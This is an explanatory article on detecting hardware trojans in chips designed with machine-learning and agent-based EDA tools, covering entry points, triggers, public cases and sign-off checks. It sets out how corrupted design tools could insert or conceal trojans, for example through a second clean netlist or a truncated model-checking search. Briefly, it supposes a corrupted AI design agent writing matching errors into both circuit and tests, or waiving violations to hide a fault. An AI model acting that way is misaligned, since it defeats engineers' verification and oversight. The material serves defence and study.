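# Hardware trojan detection in chips designed with machine-learning tools

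## What is a hardware trojan, and where could one enter a chip?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. The altered circuitry normally does nothing until some rare condition arises, so that the chip otherwise works as its buyers expect. It then leaks a secret key or stops the chip, for example. Writers on AI governance often call it a hardware backdoor. Unlike malicious software, a hardware trojan can't be deleted, so the only full cure is to replace the chip.

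"Hardware trojan" at first meant a malicious change that an untrustworthy factory might make to a chip, according to *Trojans in Early Design Steps* by Polian, Becker and Regazzoni. Factories were the first concern because many companies that design chips pay someone else, often abroad, to make them. The term now covers a malicious change at any point in a chip's creation, including one that comes from the design software. Some of that software uses trained machine-learning models to help write circuit code, place gates and check layouts. Whether anyone could find a trojan in a chip designed this way depends first on where the trojan got in.

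### From specification to silicon

A digital chip begins as a specification of what it must do. Engineers turn this into register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog, that describes the values the chip stores and how they change at each clock tick. In some projects, a high-level synthesis tool generates the RTL from a more abstract program. A logic-synthesis tool then converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of small pre-drawn building blocks called standard cells. Next, a physical-design tool positions the cells and draws the wires to produce the layout, which defines the geometric shapes on each layer of the chip and is usually a GDSII file. Engineers call all this software electronic design automation (EDA) tools. The factory uses the layout to make a set of masks, which are similar to stencils,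 then prints the layers on silicon one after another and tests the finished chips.

Few companies design every part of a chip themselves. Most license ready-made blocks, such as an encryption engine, from suppliers who may deliver RTL, a netlist or a finished layout.

Many people handle a chip's design. Polian and colleagues start with the specification, which most earlier research had ignored. Customers, engineers and marketing specialists negotiate it in a process the researchers call "somewhat chaotic", and a hostile participant could ask for a debug port that later gives access to the finished chip, or for a smart card to change its keys less often. Every later step would then implement the weakness. From the RTL to the layout, a trojan could come from the company's own staff, the suppliers of licensed blocks or the tools. The factory then has sole control of the design. In one of the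 paper's examples, a chip switches a machine off when its GPS position is wrong, and a factory could defeat the check by disconnecting a single output.

*Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) lists seven settings for an attack: the design team, block suppliers, design tools, the factory, testing, distribution, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose logic the customer loads after buying them.

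The table, which follows Polian and colleagues, shows which descriptions of the chip contain the trojan, depending on where it entered. Staff with access to the files could insert a trojan at any step before the design reaches the factory.

| Where the trojan enters | Who else could insert it | Which descriptions contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Anyone who helps to write it | Specification, RTL, netlist, layout, silicon |
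| RTL | Supplier of an RTL block; high-level synthesis tool | RTL, netlist, layout, silicon |
| Netlist | Supplier of a netlist block; logic-synthesis tool | Netlist, layout, silicon |
| Layout | Supplier of a layout block; physical-design tool | Layout, silicon |
| Masks and silicon | Factory | Silicon only |

Polian and colleagues were surprised that it makes no difference to detection whether a supplier or a tool inserted the trojan. In both cases, the netlist differs from the clean higher-level description in the same way. Who inserted the trojan matters for deterrence and blame, but which checks could detect it depends on where it entered.

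### Trigger and payload

Researchers describe a trojan by its trigger, the condition that wakes it, and its payload, what it then does.

The simplest trigger is a particular combination of signal values at one moment. A sequential trigger needs several values or operations in the right order, or a counter that reaches some number. Analogue triggers respond to physical conditions such as a lowered supply voltage or ageing transistors. A few trojans have no trigger. For example, a wire that someone has made slightly too thin will fail under heavy use.

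Payloads fall roughly into sabotage, alteration and leakage. Sabotage includes a "kill switch" that disables the chip, or subtler damage such as making a random-number generator's output easier to guess. An altering payload adds or changes a function. In one early demonstration that Polian and colleagues describe, researchers gave a microprocessor a "shadow mode" that ran instructions with full privileges, invisibly to the software, and used it to steal passwords. Leakage can be very hard to notice because the secret can leave through small variations in power consumption, or in the strength of a radio signal the chip already transmits, without appearing on any of the chip's outputs.

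Polian and colleagues point out that the researchers who built these trojans did not closely analyse how one would get into a product. They assumed a rogue insider on the design team. The demonstrations are good evidence of what a trojan could do once in place, but much weaker evidence that somebody could smuggle one in.

A hardware trojan differs from an ordinary bug in intent, which leaves no mark on the silicon. A missing permission check would look the same in the gates whether it was a mistake or deliberate. An investigator who finds one has to work out how it got there from the design files, the change history and the people involved. A documented vendor feature, such as a debug port described in the manual, is easier to classify because the buyer knows about it and can plan around it.

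Undocumented vendor features are hard to classify. Most chips have a test port, commonly one that follows the JTAG standard, and manufacturers often leave some of its commands undocumented, reserving them for factory testing and failure analysis. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, call an undocumented command a backdoor if it gives access to the customer's protected data when that should be impossible. By this definition, a chip can contain a backdoor that nobody added maliciously and that is therefore not a trojan.

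### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger watches $n$ wires and fires when they carry one particular pattern of zeros and ones. Suppose also that each wire is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others and afresh at every clock cycle. The chance of firing in any one cycle is then $p = 2^{-n}$, and the chance of at least one firing in $N$ cycles is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

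This reaches one half when $N = \ln 2 / p$, or about $0.69 \times 2^n$ cycles. The average wait is $1/p = 2^n$ cycles.

For a 24-bit trigger, $p$ is about 6 in 100 million. An even chance of seeing it fire takes about 11.6 million cycles, which a chip running at 1 GHz completes in 12 milliseconds. A simulator running at a thousand cycles a second would need a little over three hours. A 24-bit trigger therefore hides a trojan poorly, at least once someone has a real chip to test.

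The average wait for a 64-bit trigger is $2^{64}$ cycles, or about 585 years at 1 GHz. Running a thousand chips in parallel would cut that to seven months, but the attacker could cancel the gain by adding ten more wires to the trigger, which requires only a few extra gates.

Assuming uniform, independent inputs can overstate a tester's chance of triggering a trojan, because signals inside a real chip are far from uniform and some almost never take a given value. Eight independent signals that each go high once in a thousand cycles are all high in the same cycle with probability $10^{-24}$, about as rare as an 80-bit pattern on uniform wires. The assumption can also understate the tester's chance, because a tester who knows that trojans tend to use rarely active signals can find those signals and deliberately activate them, as several detection methods do.

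A trojan can also fire without being noticed. A test compares the chip's responses with the expected ones, so it catches a payload only if the payload changes a response that the test checks. Skorobogatov and Woods make this point about trojans that leak information without interfering with the chip's operation, because the responses stay correct throughout. Engineers also design factory tests to find manufacturing defects, which occur at random positions among the gates on the netlist, so the tests exercise those gates and don't target any that are missing from the netlist.

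Trojans are also small. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 16 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits in which researchers have inserted trojans for others to find. Trojans made up 340 of the 49,124 gates (0.69%), or about 21 per circuit. These circuits average about 3,000 gates each, but a commercial processor has many millions, so 21 more would not noticeably change its size or total power.

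### Two questions

Each step of the design flow produces a lower-level description that should behave the same as the one above it. Polian and colleagues treat a trojan as a step where the two descriptions stop matching. Detecting it requires comparing a description from before that step with one from after it, because two descriptions from the same side will match each other.

A trojan added at the factory does not appear in the specification, RTL, netlist or layout, so someone has to examine the chip to find it. If the trojan was added earlier, the factory reproduces the infected layout, so a chip that matches its layout perfectly still contains the trojan.

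The problem therefore comes down to two independent questions, whether the silicon matches the layout and whether the layout matches what the designers intended.

The first relies mostly on physical measurements, compared against a golden reference, meaning a chip, layout or model that the examiner assumes to be free of trojans. The second is partly mathematical, since software can compare one formal description of a circuit with another. Comparison is harder at earlier design stages. Polian and colleagues judge a trojan in the RTL the hardest to detect by comparison, because the RTL can only be compared with a specification, which is usually incomplete. For a trojan in the specification itself, there is generally no trusted original. Machine-learning design tools are used before the layout goes to the factory, so comparing the silicon with the layout would not reveal a trojan that came in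 through one of them.

### The public record

Polian and colleagues, in a paper whose latest references date from 2016, wrote that no fully documented case of a factory trojan had come to light. They mention one candidate but do not count it.

That candidate is the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. Customers load their own circuit designs into such a chip, and the designs are often worth stealing. Actel promised in its documentation that nobody could read the loaded configuration back out. Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, and Woods, of Quo Vadis Labs, tried many combinations of the available JTAG commands while measuring the chip's power consumption. They then used their own, more sensitive measuring technique to extract a secret key, which unlocked a hidden function that read the configuration out. They called this the first documented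 backdoor in a real-world chip.

After a draft became public on 28 May 2012, the press reported that China had planted a backdoor in American military hardware. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), Robert Graham accepted that the backdoor existed but saw no evidence that it was malicious or that China was involved. He thought it was probably a debugging feature. He argued that a factory would find it extremely hard to add such a complex function to someone else's design, though it might well manage a small change, such as re-enabling something the designers had meant to disable. One reader objected that Actel had explicitly sold the chip as having no readback, and that an innocent debugging feature would not excuse this. Graham called that a strong argument.

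Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the finding without the researchers' equipment, and that "there is no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. eeNews Europe reported that the company described an internal test facility for the factory, which it said was disabled in every shipped device and could be opened only with the customer's own passcode. According to Computerwoche, the researchers answered that they could recover a passcode in hours, and that full protection needed a special fuse that the company did not tell its customers about.

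Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. He also denied ever blaming China, although a letter on the same page, written to interest governments in his work, emphasizes that the chip was made there.

The ProASIC3 very probably did not contain a trojan. Nobody has shown that anyone changed the circuit maliciously. As far as anyone can tell, the silicon matched the layout and the layout matched what Actel's designers intended, but they intended to include a way in that the manual ruled out. The two comparisons would probably not have revealed it, so a customer who does not trust the designers will also want to know what they intended.

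The other famous claim came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company, and that the servers had reached Apple, Amazon and US government agencies. In *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, Meyer (2018) summarised the allegation that the chips were disguised as ordinary components and that security testers found them when Amazon was about to buy Elemental, a video-compression firm. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources.

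The companies Bloomberg named denied the story. Apple (2018) said that repeated internal investigations had found "absolutely no evidence". The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber-security agency said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Fleishman (2018), in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, reported that nobody else had been able to confirm the account, and that Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said the scenario "didn't make sense" and closely resembled a hypothetical he had explained to the reporter. Bloomberg stood by its story. In December Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. That is evidence against the story, but it came from the company with the most to lose, and testing a sample could easily miss tampering if it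 was limited to a few chosen shipments.

In February 2021, Bloomberg published a sequel to its investigation, which was already "widely disputed" according to Hackett (2021) in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. In response, Supermicro (2021) quoted the US National Security Agency as saying it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred.

The 2018 report alleged that an extra part had been added to a circuit board. Even if this were true, the part would not be a hardware trojan in the sense used here, because the processors beside it could still have matched their layouts exactly.

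Cruder kinds of tampering are better documented. In documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by The Intercept (2019), US agencies considered China adept at corrupting a computer's low-level software at the factory. The same documents describe how the United States and its allies subverted supply chains themselves, and Meyer notes that American intelligence preferred to plant its hardware while goods were in transit. An agency that can intercept shipments this way has little need to redesign a chip.

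Polian and colleagues give another reason to expect few trojans from factories. There are few chip factories, and they cannot move their equipment, so a customer who found a trojan would know whom to sue, and the factory's reputation would collapse. Polian and colleagues add that the buyer of a sensitive machine is unlikely to know which factory made its chips. This second argument is weaker for the best-known processors, whose manufacturers are public knowledge, and both arguments would be weak if a government could compel a factory to cooperate.

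A lack of known trojans is also weak evidence that none exist unless people have been looking for them. Skorobogatov, who had a scanning technique to promote, wrote in his letter that there was no economical or timely way to tell whether a factory had altered a design. If he was roughly right, most buyers of a chip containing a trojan would never have found out.

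## Which design steps do machine-learning tools now perform, and who checks the result?

Machine learning is now used in almost every step between the specification and the layout. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) surveyed the security problems of such tools in *The Dark Side* and found research models at nearly every stage of design. EDA vendors had already built a few into their products. They have since added language models that write RTL, as well as agents, programs that use a language model to plan a long task and run other tools to carry it out.

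The harm a corrupted tool could do depends on what it can change. An optimiser chooses among legal arrangements of an existing circuit. A predictor quickly estimates what a slow check would find. A generator writes new logic. Vendors don't classify their products this way, and some products do all three jobs, but these categories help in judging whether a corrupted tool could add a circuit, weaken one or hide a fault.

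### Optimisers

Synthesis and physical-design tools have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells, and changing one can alter the whole layout. A single run can take hours to days, according to a director at Cadence, one of the largest chip-design software companies, in Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*. Engineers can therefore try only a few combinations by hand. Cadence's Cerebrus and DSO.ai, from its rival Synopsys, automate the search. They pick settings, run the ordinary tools, measure the power, speed and area of the result, and use those measurements to pick the next settings. This kind of machine learning is already routine. DSO.ai dates from 2020 and has been used for more than 100 production tape-outs (releases of finished designs to the factory), according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously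 using AI*.

Other optimisers arrange the circuit themselves. The best-known example places macros, which are large ready-made blocks, mostly memories. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google treated placement as a game and trained a model to play it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. Xie and colleagues note that the space of possible placements is much larger than that of Go.

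1. Before each move, the model receives the state: the netlist, encoded as a graph of components and connections, the positions of the macros already on the chip, and the next macro to place.
2. The action is the choice of one square on a grid that covers the chip area. The program rules out squares where the macro would not fit, and the model assigns a probability to each of the others.
3. After the last macro, a conventional algorithm arranges the standard cells around the macros in clusters.
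4. The reward is zero for every move except the last, when the program scores the whole placement:

$$R = -(W + \lambda C + \gamma D)$$

Here $W$ is the estimated wire length, $C$ is congestion (how many wires compete for the same space), $D$ is cell density, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights the engineers choose. To estimate $W$, for each wire the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the wire must connect, then adds the rectangle's width and height. A wire connecting points at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,5) needs a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so its estimated length is 8.

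5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that moves leading to higher rewards become more likely, and the game starts again. Google's researchers trained the model on earlier chip blocks first, so that it needed less practice on a new one.

Google reported that its reinforcement-learning method for placing large circuit blocks matched or beat human experts within six hours, and used it on its own AI chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that an older randomised search and a commercial tool often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. The dispute remains unresolved.

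Each move in this game changes only where a macro sits, without adding or reconnecting gates, so a model confined to these moves could not insert a trojan into the netlist even if someone had corrupted it. Commercial physical-design tools also insert gates to strengthen weak signals and swap cells for larger or smaller ones, so a corrupted tool could add a circuit. A search that only chooses settings for these tools could not add one, as long as the tools themselves are uncorrupted.

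An optimiser could still weaken a circuit. Engineers sometimes duplicate logic so that a fault in one copy shows up as a disagreement with the other. Because the duplicate does not change what the chip computes, a synthesis tool may merge the two copies to save area unless someone has marked them to be kept. A search rewarded for small area would favour settings that do this, even with no attacker involved. The reward in Google's game also has no term for security, and adding one would require expressing security as a number.

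Optimisers don't decide whether a design passes, so they have little chance to hide a fault directly. But a corrupted optimiser could favour arrangements with flaws that no check measures.

### Predictors

A full check of a layout is accurate but comes late. If the wires in one corner do not fit, the engineers have to return to placement and repeat everything after it. Predictors flag such problems earlier. The congestion models that Xie and colleagues studied take a stack of maps of a placed design and return one map, which marks each spot 1 if the model predicts trouble there and 0 if it does not. Their dataset contained 7,131 placements of 74 circuits. Such models typically run orders of magnitude faster than the tools they imitate.

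Machine-learning predictions can also be wrong without an attack. Xie and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the layouts of small, old Arm processors made with 40-nanometre technology, which can't be expected to do well on Arm's latest 5-nanometre server processors. Predictions are therefore least trustworthy for the newest chips, where engineers probably also want them most because the full checks take longest.

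A predictor returns a map and does not change the circuit, so a corrupted one could not add circuitry. It could hide a fault by marking a bad spot as clean, and researchers have fooled and poisoned models of this kind. A full check of the same spot would still catch the fault, though the false answer would waste engineers' time. If they skip that check because the predictor is usually right, nothing else will find the fault. A corrupted predictor could also weaken a circuit indirectly if an optimiser uses its predictions as a reward, because the optimiser will favour designs that the predictor scores well.

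Xie and colleagues describe commercial tools that come without a trained model, so the customer, rather than the vendor, trains one on its own designs using a method the vendor keeps hidden. The customer would then have to trust both that method and its own archive of past layouts.

### Generators

In March, Synopsys (2026) announced a workflow that writes RTL from natural language and a formal specification, then runs lint checks, which scan code for suspicious constructions. Customers report more modest uses. A senior vice president at Fujitsu, quoted in Synopsys's launch announcement for its later range of agents, credits the tools with a 10–30% productivity gain in writing RTL. He attributes the gain to wrapper modules (code that connects a block to its surroundings), modules with adjustable sizes, tidying of existing code, and assertions, which are statements that a simulator checks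 as the circuit runs. Little of this work involves the core of a processor. Simon Moore, a professor of computer engineering at Cambridge, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles* that most manufacturers do not let AI make architectural decisions, because those are much harder to undo.

Machine-learning tools also draw cell layouts. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said AI had cut the time needed to move a standard-cell library to a new process from ten months for eight engineers to one night. He added that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a whole new graphics processor.

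A corrupted generator could do all three kinds of harm. It could add a circuit or weaken one by leaving out a permission check. If it also writes the assertions, it could hide the fault by leaving out the assertion that would have caught it.

### The Jalapeño chip

The most prominent recent case is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its models had helped "accelerate parts of the design and optimization process". Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether the two companies had used AI extensively. OpenAI gave more detail in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which credits AI with exploring implementations, shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and optimising the chip's arithmetic circuits.

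At Hot Chips 2026, an industry conference, OpenAI's engineers said they had combined an internal model with XLS, a toolkit that produces Verilog from more abstract code, and made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). They claimed a 56% improvement over a human baseline on one multiplier, but ServeTheHome's live notes do not specify whether this was in power, speed or area. OpenAI also claimed area savings of 8% in the vector units and 10% in the matrix engine, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

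OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, while ServeTheHome dates the nine months from the first RTL, so both figures can be right. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's implementation skill and close cooperation between hardware and software teams, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the speed came from AI. The public statements support the claim that models improved particular circuits and shortened the engineers' working cycle, but not the claim that AI designed the chip.

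Arithmetic circuits are a fairly safe place to use a generator, because the correct output is known for every input. A multiplier that takes two 16-bit numbers has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible input pairs, which a computer could test in 72 minutes at a million pairs a second. Even testing every pair would miss a trojan with a sequential trigger. OpenAI did not describe in either announcement how its engineers checked the circuits that the models had changed.

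### Agents that run long tasks

An agent can combine the three roles. At a conference in July 2026, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated one that carries out verification, which tests whether the RTL does what the specification requires. The agent works from the test plan through to "coverage closure", the point at which the tests have exercised a target share of the design's behaviour. Synopsys claims that the agent is up to 50 times faster than the company's own verification workflows without it, but has published no independent test.

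Synopsys has since made this part of AgentEngineer, a range it describes as autonomous. One of the range's agents handles implementation through to sign-off, including placement, routing, timing and design rules. Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that it plans general availability for the end of 2026, and it reports more than 50 customer engagements. AheadComputing, a processor company, said that the implementation agent had reduced manual work but did not say by how much. Cadence quotes the chief operating officer of Socionext, a chip company, as saying that Socionext is deploying Cadence's physical-design agent in its production environment and expects productivity to rise up to fivefold. In late 2026, agents of this kind are only beginning to enter production.

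When a test fails, the verification agent reads the logs, groups the errors, forms a hypothesis about the cause and checks it against the recorded signals. It then rewrites small parts of the RTL to show that the fix works, and lists the fixes. It therefore needs permission to edit the circuit during testing. The same agent also writes RTL, according to Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems*. If one model writes both the circuit and its tests, it can misread the specification the same way in both, and the tests will pass. A corrupted model could deliberately introduce matching errors in both.

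Agents also bring in new suppliers. Synopsys (2026) has further trained Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, for its verification agent, and customers can plug in other models they choose. OpenAI will host a specialised model called GPT-Synopsys. Companies that train language models could therefore also introduce a trojan through a design tool, as possibly could whoever wrote the text and code that those models learned from.

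### What still checks the design

The agents run on top of conventional software. Synopsys says that its underlying engines "execute the requested work" and make no decisions. When Cadence trains its Maestro models, it scores their output with deterministic solvers, which are programs that calculate an answer by fixed rules. This training discourages errors in what the solvers measure, but not other errors.

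Before manufacture, a design must still pass the sign-off checks. The exact list varies between companies and factories, but the usual ones are these.

| Check | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Does the netlist compute the same function as the RTL? |
| Layout versus schematic | Do the shapes in the layout form the components and connections in the netlist? |
| Static timing analysis | Does every signal arrive in time, across the expected range of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation? |
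| Signal integrity | Do neighbouring wires disturb each other? |
| Power integrity | Does every cell receive enough voltage, and will the wires survive the current? |
| Electrical rules | Are there unconnected inputs or other unsafe connections? |
| Design rules | Do the widths and spacings meet the factory's limits? |
| Lithography checks | Will any shapes print badly even though they obey the rules? |

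Only equivalence checking and layout versus schematic compare one description of the circuit with another. The other checks test whether the factory can make the chip and whether it will run reliably. AI is also reaching this stage. In Synopsys's launch announcement, a director at the chip manufacturer TSMC says that agents are speeding up power integrity analysis. The calculation can stay conventional, but engineers also decide how to set up a check and which violations to waive. An agent that took over those decisions could hide a fault without changing the checker.

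People still make the final decisions. Synopsys says that humans control the crucial approval points, though its customers can reduce their intervention as they gain confidence. Tom's Hardware notes that no vendor has said when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer. Domenic Forte, who researches chip security at the University of Florida, told Tom's Hardware that he would treat an AI designer "like a brilliant new hire" and check everything it produces. That is sound advice, but it takes a lot of work. Moore estimates that verification already takes more than half the effort of bringing many chips to market.

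Design checks often seem to miss ordinary errors, which nobody is trying to hide. In a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming a single cause, and some of the extra manufacturing rounds probably had nothing to do with a missed mistake.

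### Four kinds of opacity

A chip designed with machine learning can be "opaque" in four senses, and three of them are older than machine learning.

Machine-learning tools make design choices harder to explain. An engineer can follow the code of a conventional placement program, even if its result looks arbitrary, but nobody can tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it put a memory in one corner. This makes a suspicious circuit harder to trace to its origin, but a check on the finished netlist works the same way whatever produced it.

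For decades, chip companies have run commercial synthesis and layout software without seeing its source code. Trained models add weights and training data to what customers can't inspect. Customers may run Cadence's Maestro models on their own machines, which protects their designs and lets them keep a fixed copy, but they still can't interpret the weights.

Some design runs cannot be repeated exactly. This problem predates machine learning, since layout tools can use random starting points or split work between processors in ways that change the result, though engineers can often avoid it by fixing the version and settings. Agents make it worse because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a company that hosts the model may update it between runs. Engineers can test a suspect tool by running it again on a clean computer and comparing the outputs, but if an untampered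 tool can also produce different outputs, a difference does not prove tampering. If engineers keep the output of every step, they can at least check the files that led to the chip.

A processor with 50 billion transistors is too large for one person to inspect, since it would take almost 1,600 years at one second per transistor. No engineer has read the whole layout of a large chip for decades, so machine learning did not remove a human reader from that step. Engineers have always written RTL, however, and their colleagues have reviewed it. If a generator writes more RTL than a team has time to read, the design loses that human check.

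## Would the standard checks catch a design tool that inserts a trojan?

An attacker can corrupt a design tool that uses no machine learning. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov argued in *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (2008) that an attacker could add a trojan by altering the design software, or only the short scripts that engineers write to run it. (CAD, computer-aided design, is another name for EDA.) A script could edit the Verilog before synthesis or the netlist afterwards. Every later tool would then treat the extra gates as an ordinary part of the circuit.

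They took the idea from an argument about compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a C compiler that he had altered to recognise Unix's login program and add a second password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again. After he deleted them from the source, it looked clean, but the altered compiler still inserted them into every new compiler it built from that source. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect anyone from an untrusted compiler, and that he could have done the same with any other program that handles programs.

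A logic-synthesis tool translates RTL much as a compiler translates source code, so reading the RTL would not reveal a trojan that the tool adds. Unlike the victims of Thompson's compiler attack, though, chip designers routinely use a separate program, an equivalence checker, to compare the translation with the original.

### Attacks through each kind of tool

Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019), in *CAD-Base*, examined the design flow one tool at a time. They suggested that a vendor might corrupt its own tool because it sells circuit blocks that compete with its customers' own, or because its government forces it to. Polian and colleagues had thought this unlikely for the large vendors, because exposure would ruin them. They considered it more realistic that an intruder would break into a design company's network and replace its copy of a tool.

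Basu and colleagues altered open-source tools directly. They could not change the code of commercial tools, so they imitated corruption with scripts and false data files. Most of their tests included the Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor used in commercial products.

| Tool | What a corrupted version could do | Would a later check catch it? | Impact, as rated by Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
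| High-level synthesis | Add hidden operations, or make an encryption engine skip steps | Probably not, because later checks treat its RTL as correct | High |
| Verification | Search less thoroughly than the engineers asked | No | High |
| Logic synthesis | Add a forbidden change of state | Yes, equivalence checking | Low |
| Placement and routing | Weaken wiring or power supply, or add a trojan to the layout | Not if it gives the checkers a clean netlist | High |
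| Timing analysis | Use false gate delays, so that slow chips pass | No | Medium |
| Post-silicon validation (debugging finished chips) | Record less useful signals | No | Low |
| Manufacturing test | Leave some faults untested | No | Low |

The last three tools cannot add a trojan themselves. They could only help to conceal a defect or a change made at the factory.

In the high-level synthesis test, Basu and colleagues changed Bambu, an open-source tool. One of its outputs was an engine for AES-192, an encryption method that scrambles data in 12 rounds. When a secret sequence of inputs arrived, the round counter went up by two each time, so the engine ran only six rounds. The researchers cite work showing that an attacker can recover the key when the engine runs eight rounds or fewer. The change added less than 2% to the circuit's area.

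For verification, they used a bounded model checker, which looks for violations of a stated rule within a fixed number of clock cycles. One test circuit contained a trojan that activated after four inputs in sequence. A four-cycle search found it and a three-cycle search did not, and they got the same result with a trojan in the Cortex-M0. A corrupted checker could therefore hide a trojan by stopping early without reporting it. To detect this, they suggest planting an error that appears only in the last cycle of the search. If the tool passes the design, it has cut the search short. This test would miss a tool that stops early only for a few security rules, unless the engineers planted an error for each of those rules.

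### The placement-and-routing gap

A placement-and-routing tool adds gates of its own, so it has to write out a new netlist when it finishes. According to Basu and colleagues, it writes two. Engineers use one for timing analysis and formal verification, and the other as the reference for the layout-versus-schematic check. Nobody compares the two netlists. A corrupted tool could put a trojan in the layout and the reference netlist but leave the other netlist clean, and both formal verification and the layout-versus-schematic check would pass.

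The researchers rated this attack as high impact but did not build it. They tested weaker forms of sabotage instead. In one experiment, a script forced wires closer together, which increased the number of wire pairs at risk of interference in every design they tried. In another, they removed 38 pairs of power connections from the Cortex-M0's layout, and parts of the processor received too little voltage.

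Polian and colleagues had called layout trojans "perhaps the least problematic threat", because the layout-versus-schematic check would report any difference from the netlist. The two papers' conclusions differ less than they seem to, because the check catches the trojan if engineers compare the layout with a netlist they have already verified, but misses it if they accept whichever netlist the layout tool provides.

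Basu and colleagues thought that closing the gap would require software to convert a GDSII layout back into a netlist, and wrote that none existed. A simpler fix seems possible because the suspect netlist is already a file. Engineers could check that file for equivalence with the RTL, then use it, unchanged, as the reference for checking the layout. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness* describes equivalence checking as a way to confirm a design's integrity through both synthesis and place-and-route, so the extra step would fit existing practice. Both checkers should come from someone other than the layout tool's vendor.

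### How equivalence checking works

Suppose the RTL describes a circuit with three inputs that outputs 1 when $A$ is 1 and at least one of $B$ and $C$ is 1. Written out with three gates, it is

$$O = (A \land B) \lor (A \land C),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". A synthesis tool saves a gate by producing

$$O' = A \land (B \lor C).$$

The checker compares them as follows.

1. It connects both circuits to the same three inputs.
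2. It feeds the two outputs into an exclusive-or gate, whose output $D$ is 1 only when $O$ and $O'$ differ. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter.
3. It passes the miter to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and asks for values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ that make $D = 1$.
4. If the solver finds some, the circuits differ on that input. If it proves that there are none, the circuits are equivalent.

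The solver covers all eight possible inputs with two cases. When $A$ is 0, both outputs are 0 whatever the other inputs are. When $A$ is 1, both outputs equal $B \lor C$. So $D$ is never 1, and the solver has proved that the two circuits agree on every input.

Now suppose a corrupted tool returns

$$O'' = (A \land (B \lor C)) \lor (B \land C).$$

The altered circuit agrees with the original on seven of the eight inputs. The solver returns the eighth, $A=0$, $B=1$, $C=1$, where the original gives 0 and the altered circuit gives 1. An engineer can confirm the difference by simulating that input.

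A rare trigger protects a trojan much less against equivalence checking than against testing, because the solver searches for a difference between the two designs instead of waiting for one to occur. A 64-bit trigger would take centuries to fire by chance, but the solver can find it as it would any other pattern.

Real chips also store values in registers. The usual method pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, treats the stored values as extra inputs, and compares the logic that feeds each pair. If the paired registers start with the same values and always receive the same values, they will match at every clock tick.

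Equivalence checking also works against a trojan described by Roy and colleagues, which a hidden counter keeps inactive for hours or weeks, longer than any factory test or simulation runs. The counter needs its own registers, which have no counterparts in the RTL. If they can affect any of the original registers or outputs, the solver will find values for which the two versions differ.

The method is harder to apply when a tool moves registers or stores their contents in a different code, because the pairs no longer match. It's harder still for high-level synthesis, which starts from a program that has no registers to pair. Basu and colleagues describe checking RTL against such a program as an open problem. Polian and colleagues warn that some circuits are too large for checkers, and that the simplifications engineers use to check a large circuit could remove the trojan from the version being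 compared.

### What the proof assumes

An equivalence proof shows that two files describe the same function. It does not show that the RTL was clean to begin with.

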